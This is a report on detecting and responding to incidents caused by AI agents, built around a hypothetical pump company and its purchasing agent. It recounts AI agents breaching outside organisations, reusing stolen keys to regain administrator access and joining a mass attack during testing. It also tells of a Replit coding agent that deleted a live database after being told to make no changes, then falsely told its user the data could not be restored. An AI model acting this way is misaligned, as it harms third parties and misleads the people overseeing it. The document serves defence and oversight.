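In a similar case, Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the breaches dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

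Unlike incident reports, a simulation can show how often such behaviour occurs. The Next Web reported in September on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The targets were simulated, so no one had to be notified and no damage had to be repaired. These rates are not estimates for a purchasing agent that has its normal safeguards and no reason to attack anything.

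### Two cases in ordinary companies

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. According to his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin noticed quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. The agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he tried the restore function himself and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

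In this case, the main risk of delay came after detection. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could restore in minutes. A list of available backups, kept somewhere the agent can't edit, would have shown him that the data was recoverable.

Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer databases. Human attackers stole the credentials, called tokens, that Drift used for those connections. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce databases between 8 and 18 August 2025. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

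The attackers' activity in a customer's database appeared to come from Drift, a chat product. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said it learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it. It later found that the intruder had entered its Salesforce system on 12 August. A baseline for Drift's account could have shortened this delay, because a chat product has little reason to export large volumes of support records at once. Customers would have needed to collect the database's query logs and set a separate baseline for each connected product. According to Google, the attackers deleted their export jobs, but the logs survived and customers could use them to work out what had been taken.

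The table compares the cases with the most complete dates.

| Case | Action | First record that showed it | Who noticed | Detection delay | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI's record of the run | OpenAI, in a search of old runs | Up to 54 days | Agency took the portal offline on 15 September |
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | Network alert on 27 June | On-call staff, who let the tests continue; other responders after the outage | 9 days | Server offline on 5 July |
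| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Records at both companies | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Up to 5 days; 9 days | OpenAI blocked the tests on 20 July |
| Replit | July 2025 | The missing data | The user | Short, since he was present | User restored the database |
| Salesloft Drift, at Cloudflare | 12 August 2025 | Salesforce logs | Salesforce and Salesloft, who told Cloudflare | 11 days | Tokens revoked on 20 August |

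These cases became public because somebody noticed them, so they don't show the typical delay. Intrusions that nobody has found yet may have longer delays than any in the table.

### What it costs to search old logs

OpenAI is now searching its records back to November 2025 for other cases. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of logs. It uses roughly 7,000 graphics processors and, by OpenAI's own estimate, costs more than half a million dollars a day. That is about $3 per processor per hour, so the figure probably covers little beyond computing. A month costs at least $15 million, and OpenAI has said the review will take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

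The search begins with a broad pass over the logs. AI models then narrow the results in three further passes before human investigators look at each case. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. Some cases involve agents posting unwanted messages on websites, so a notification doesn't necessarily mean that an agent took private information. OpenAI has found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

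METR's investigation was much narrower, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. It still used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

Most companies would pay far less. The larger company in the earlier examples keeps the full context of its agents' actions for 90 days. At 10,000 sessions a day and 20,000 tokens each, a capable model would have to read

$$90 \times 10{,}000 \times 20{,}000 = 18\ \text{billion tokens}$$

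At $2 per million tokens, this would cost $36,000. Screening the sessions with a small model first would reduce that to about $3,600. People would then have to check the alerts. At the earlier estimate of 40 a day, 90 days of logs would produce 3,600 alerts, and a reviewer who checks 18 a day would need 200 working days.

Narrowing the search first saves most of that work. If the company has kept decision records, an investigator can list every change of bank details whose only source was an outside email, and have a model read just those sessions. At 5,000 bank-detail changes a year, at most about 1,200 would fall within the 90 days, and reading them would cost around $50. This search would miss a fraud that used another method, so the broad search may still be worth paying for after a serious incident.

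### The response, in order

Suppose that on Tuesday 6 October the pump company's evening comparison of settings shows that the castings supplier's account number changed and that nobody telephoned to confirm it. The detection delay is about 11 hours. If the company had waited for the supplier to ask about its missing payment, the delay might have been a month.

OpenAI plans to specify who may stop an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The pump company also needs to put in writing who may do each of these things, and name a deputy for each person.

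| Step | At the pump company | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the session | Halt the agent and its helpers; cancel tomorrow's 07:00 task | Whoever is on call, without asking anyone |
| 2. Revoke its credentials | Block its accounts for the mailbox, supplier database and payment service | On-call IT administrator |
| 3. Preserve the logs | Pause scheduled deletion; copy the harness machine, the email and the settings | Administrator of the log service, who is outside the agent's team |
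| 4. Find related sessions | Search for the account ending 7715, the sender and similar changes | Investigator with access to the encrypted emails |
| 5. Reverse the effects | Ask the bank to recall the £48,000; restore the correct account number | Finance director |
| 6. Notify those affected | Tell the castings supplier and any others whose details changed | A named executive, with legal advice |

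Calling the bank is an exception to this order. Payments get harder to recover by the hour, so one person should do it while another stops the agent.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders needed a reason to stop the tests and didn't think they had one. The company now expects staff who receive an urgent page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page. The pump company can use an even stricter rule, because a false alarm means only that a clerk processes a few dozen invoices by hand.

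Whoever stops the agent should leave its machine intact. Deleting the machine would also end the session, but it could destroy records that the harness hadn't yet sent to the log service.

Ending the session doesn't help if someone has copied the agent's credentials. The IT administrator also has to revoke those credentials and replace any key that can create new ones. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found signing keys that agents running on a different model had stolen and left behind in an earlier run, and used them to regain administrator access. After revoking a credential, someone should try to log in with it to confirm that it no longer works.

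Shared accounts slow this step down. If the purchasing agent uses the same service account as the payroll program, blocking that account also stops payroll, so the administrator will hesitate. A separate account for each agent avoids the problem.

To preserve the evidence, the company should pause deletion everywhere it might be stored, including any vendor's log exports, before anyone starts repairs. Restoring the supplier's record first could overwrite the last modification time and the name of the account that made the change. The investigator should also copy the prompt, tool descriptions and permissions as they stood that morning, because the agent's developers will want to start fixing them.

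**Finding related sessions.** The account ending 7715 is the best search term, since other suppliers' payments may be going there too. The investigator should then look for other emails from the same sender, sessions that read the same attachment, and changes of bank details made without a phone call. At OpenAI, one agent's session would have shown very little of what happened. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

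The search should cover what the agent left behind as well as what it did. The castings email is still in the mailbox, and a restarted agent might act on it again. Notes in the agent's long-term memory, files in shared folders and tasks it scheduled could also lead it to repeat its actions.

Outside organisations can supply search terms the company lacks. OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's by comparing credentials and account names. The pump company's bank may know of other customers who paid into the account ending 7715.

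Before restoring the account ending 3308, someone should phone the supplier on a number recorded before the incident, in case an earlier change was fraudulent too. As Lemkin's experience shows, nobody should rely on what the agent says can be undone. The finance manager set up the agent's daily task and may have given it risky instructions, so someone more senior should approve the repairs.

The company has to decide in advance which incidents it will report. OpenAI's criteria are that a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and it says it errs on the side of telling people. The pump company could adopt an equally simple rule, such as telling any supplier whose bank details the agent changed without confirmation. If the incident exposed personal data, data-protection law may also require the company to tell the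 regulator within 72 hours.

The message should reach a person, so the company can keep a phone number for someone who handles security or payments at each important supplier. The message should state what happened and when, list what the company doesn't yet know, and include the relevant log entries so that the recipient can check them at once. The company should also arrange for incoming warnings to reach someone quickly, because the next one may concern its own agent.

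Restarting the agent needs separate approval. OpenAI's tests resumed two days after responders had found the compromised server, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Before restarting its agent, the pump company should run the castings email through a test copy and confirm that the harness now holds the payment. Someone other than the manager whose invoices are waiting to be processed should approve the restart.

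### How prepared companies say they are

Few companies report having such controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 people in January 2026, and only 11% said their organisation automatically blocks unauthorised agent actions. In a Salt Labs survey, 12.5% of respondents said they could consistently trace an agent's full path through their systems.

Salt Labs is the research arm of Salt Security, which sells products for securing the connections that agents use, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. Security vendors also commission many of the Alliance's surveys, so readers may want to check who paid for this one before relying on it. People choose whether to answer surveys like these, and those who do may be more worried about agents than most, or better informed. The 11% could therefore be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of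 418, which is about three percentage points.

The survey answers are also untested. A security manager may say that the company can trace an agent's path because it bought a product advertised as doing so. In June 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have said in a survey that it had network monitoring and on-call staff around its research systems. Both worked on 27 June, but the tests continued.

### Two tests of the monitoring

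A company can test how long its people take to notice and stop a violation by planting a harmless one in its live systems. OpenAI is adding similar tests to its research environment, using decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them and programs that regularly probe its controls.

The pump company could create a dummy supplier and send the purchasing agent a £1 invoice for it, with a note giving new bank details. Both the old and the new accounts belong to the pump company, so no money leaves it. If the agent refuses to change the details, a script can make the change through the agent's account, because the exercise tests the monitoring and the response. Two people should know about it in advance, and one of them must be able to call it off. An exercise at night might produce these times:

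| Time | Event | Since the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The agent's account changes the dummy supplier's bank details | 0 |
| 02:10:05 | An alert reaches the on-call engineer's phone | 5 seconds |
| 02:34 | The engineer opens the alert | 24 minutes |
| 02:41 | The engineer stops the session | 31 minutes |
| 03:30 | The supplier database refuses the agent's old credentials | 80 minutes |

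The software detected the problem in five seconds, so the company would benefit much more from making its phone alerts harder to miss than from speeding up detection. It should also find out why revoking the credentials took another 49 minutes, during which anyone who had stolen a copy could have kept using them.

One successful exercise is weak evidence that the monitoring works. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be up to about 10% even after 30 exercises without a miss, and that limit applies only to violations like the ones the company planted. The company should therefore vary the action, the time of day and the person on call. Afterwards, someone should label the planted sessions so that they don't become part of the agent's baseline.

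The second exercise is to reconstruct one of yesterday's sessions from the logs alone. The company should pick a payment at random from the payment service's records, not from the agent's own log. Someone who didn't build the agent then gets an hour to answer five questions without speaking to its developers or asking the agent:

- Who started the session, and what was the task?
- What had the agent read before it acted?
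- What did it change, and what were the old values?
- Who approved each change?
- Which versions of the model and prompt were in use?

A second person checks the answers against the supplier database and the original documents. If the session involved a helper agent or a vendor-hosted tool, the reconstruction must also cover the work done there, because identifiers often get lost between systems.

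The company should record how long the reconstruction took and which questions went unanswered. If one session takes the full hour, an incident with 200 related sessions would take one investigator 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks.
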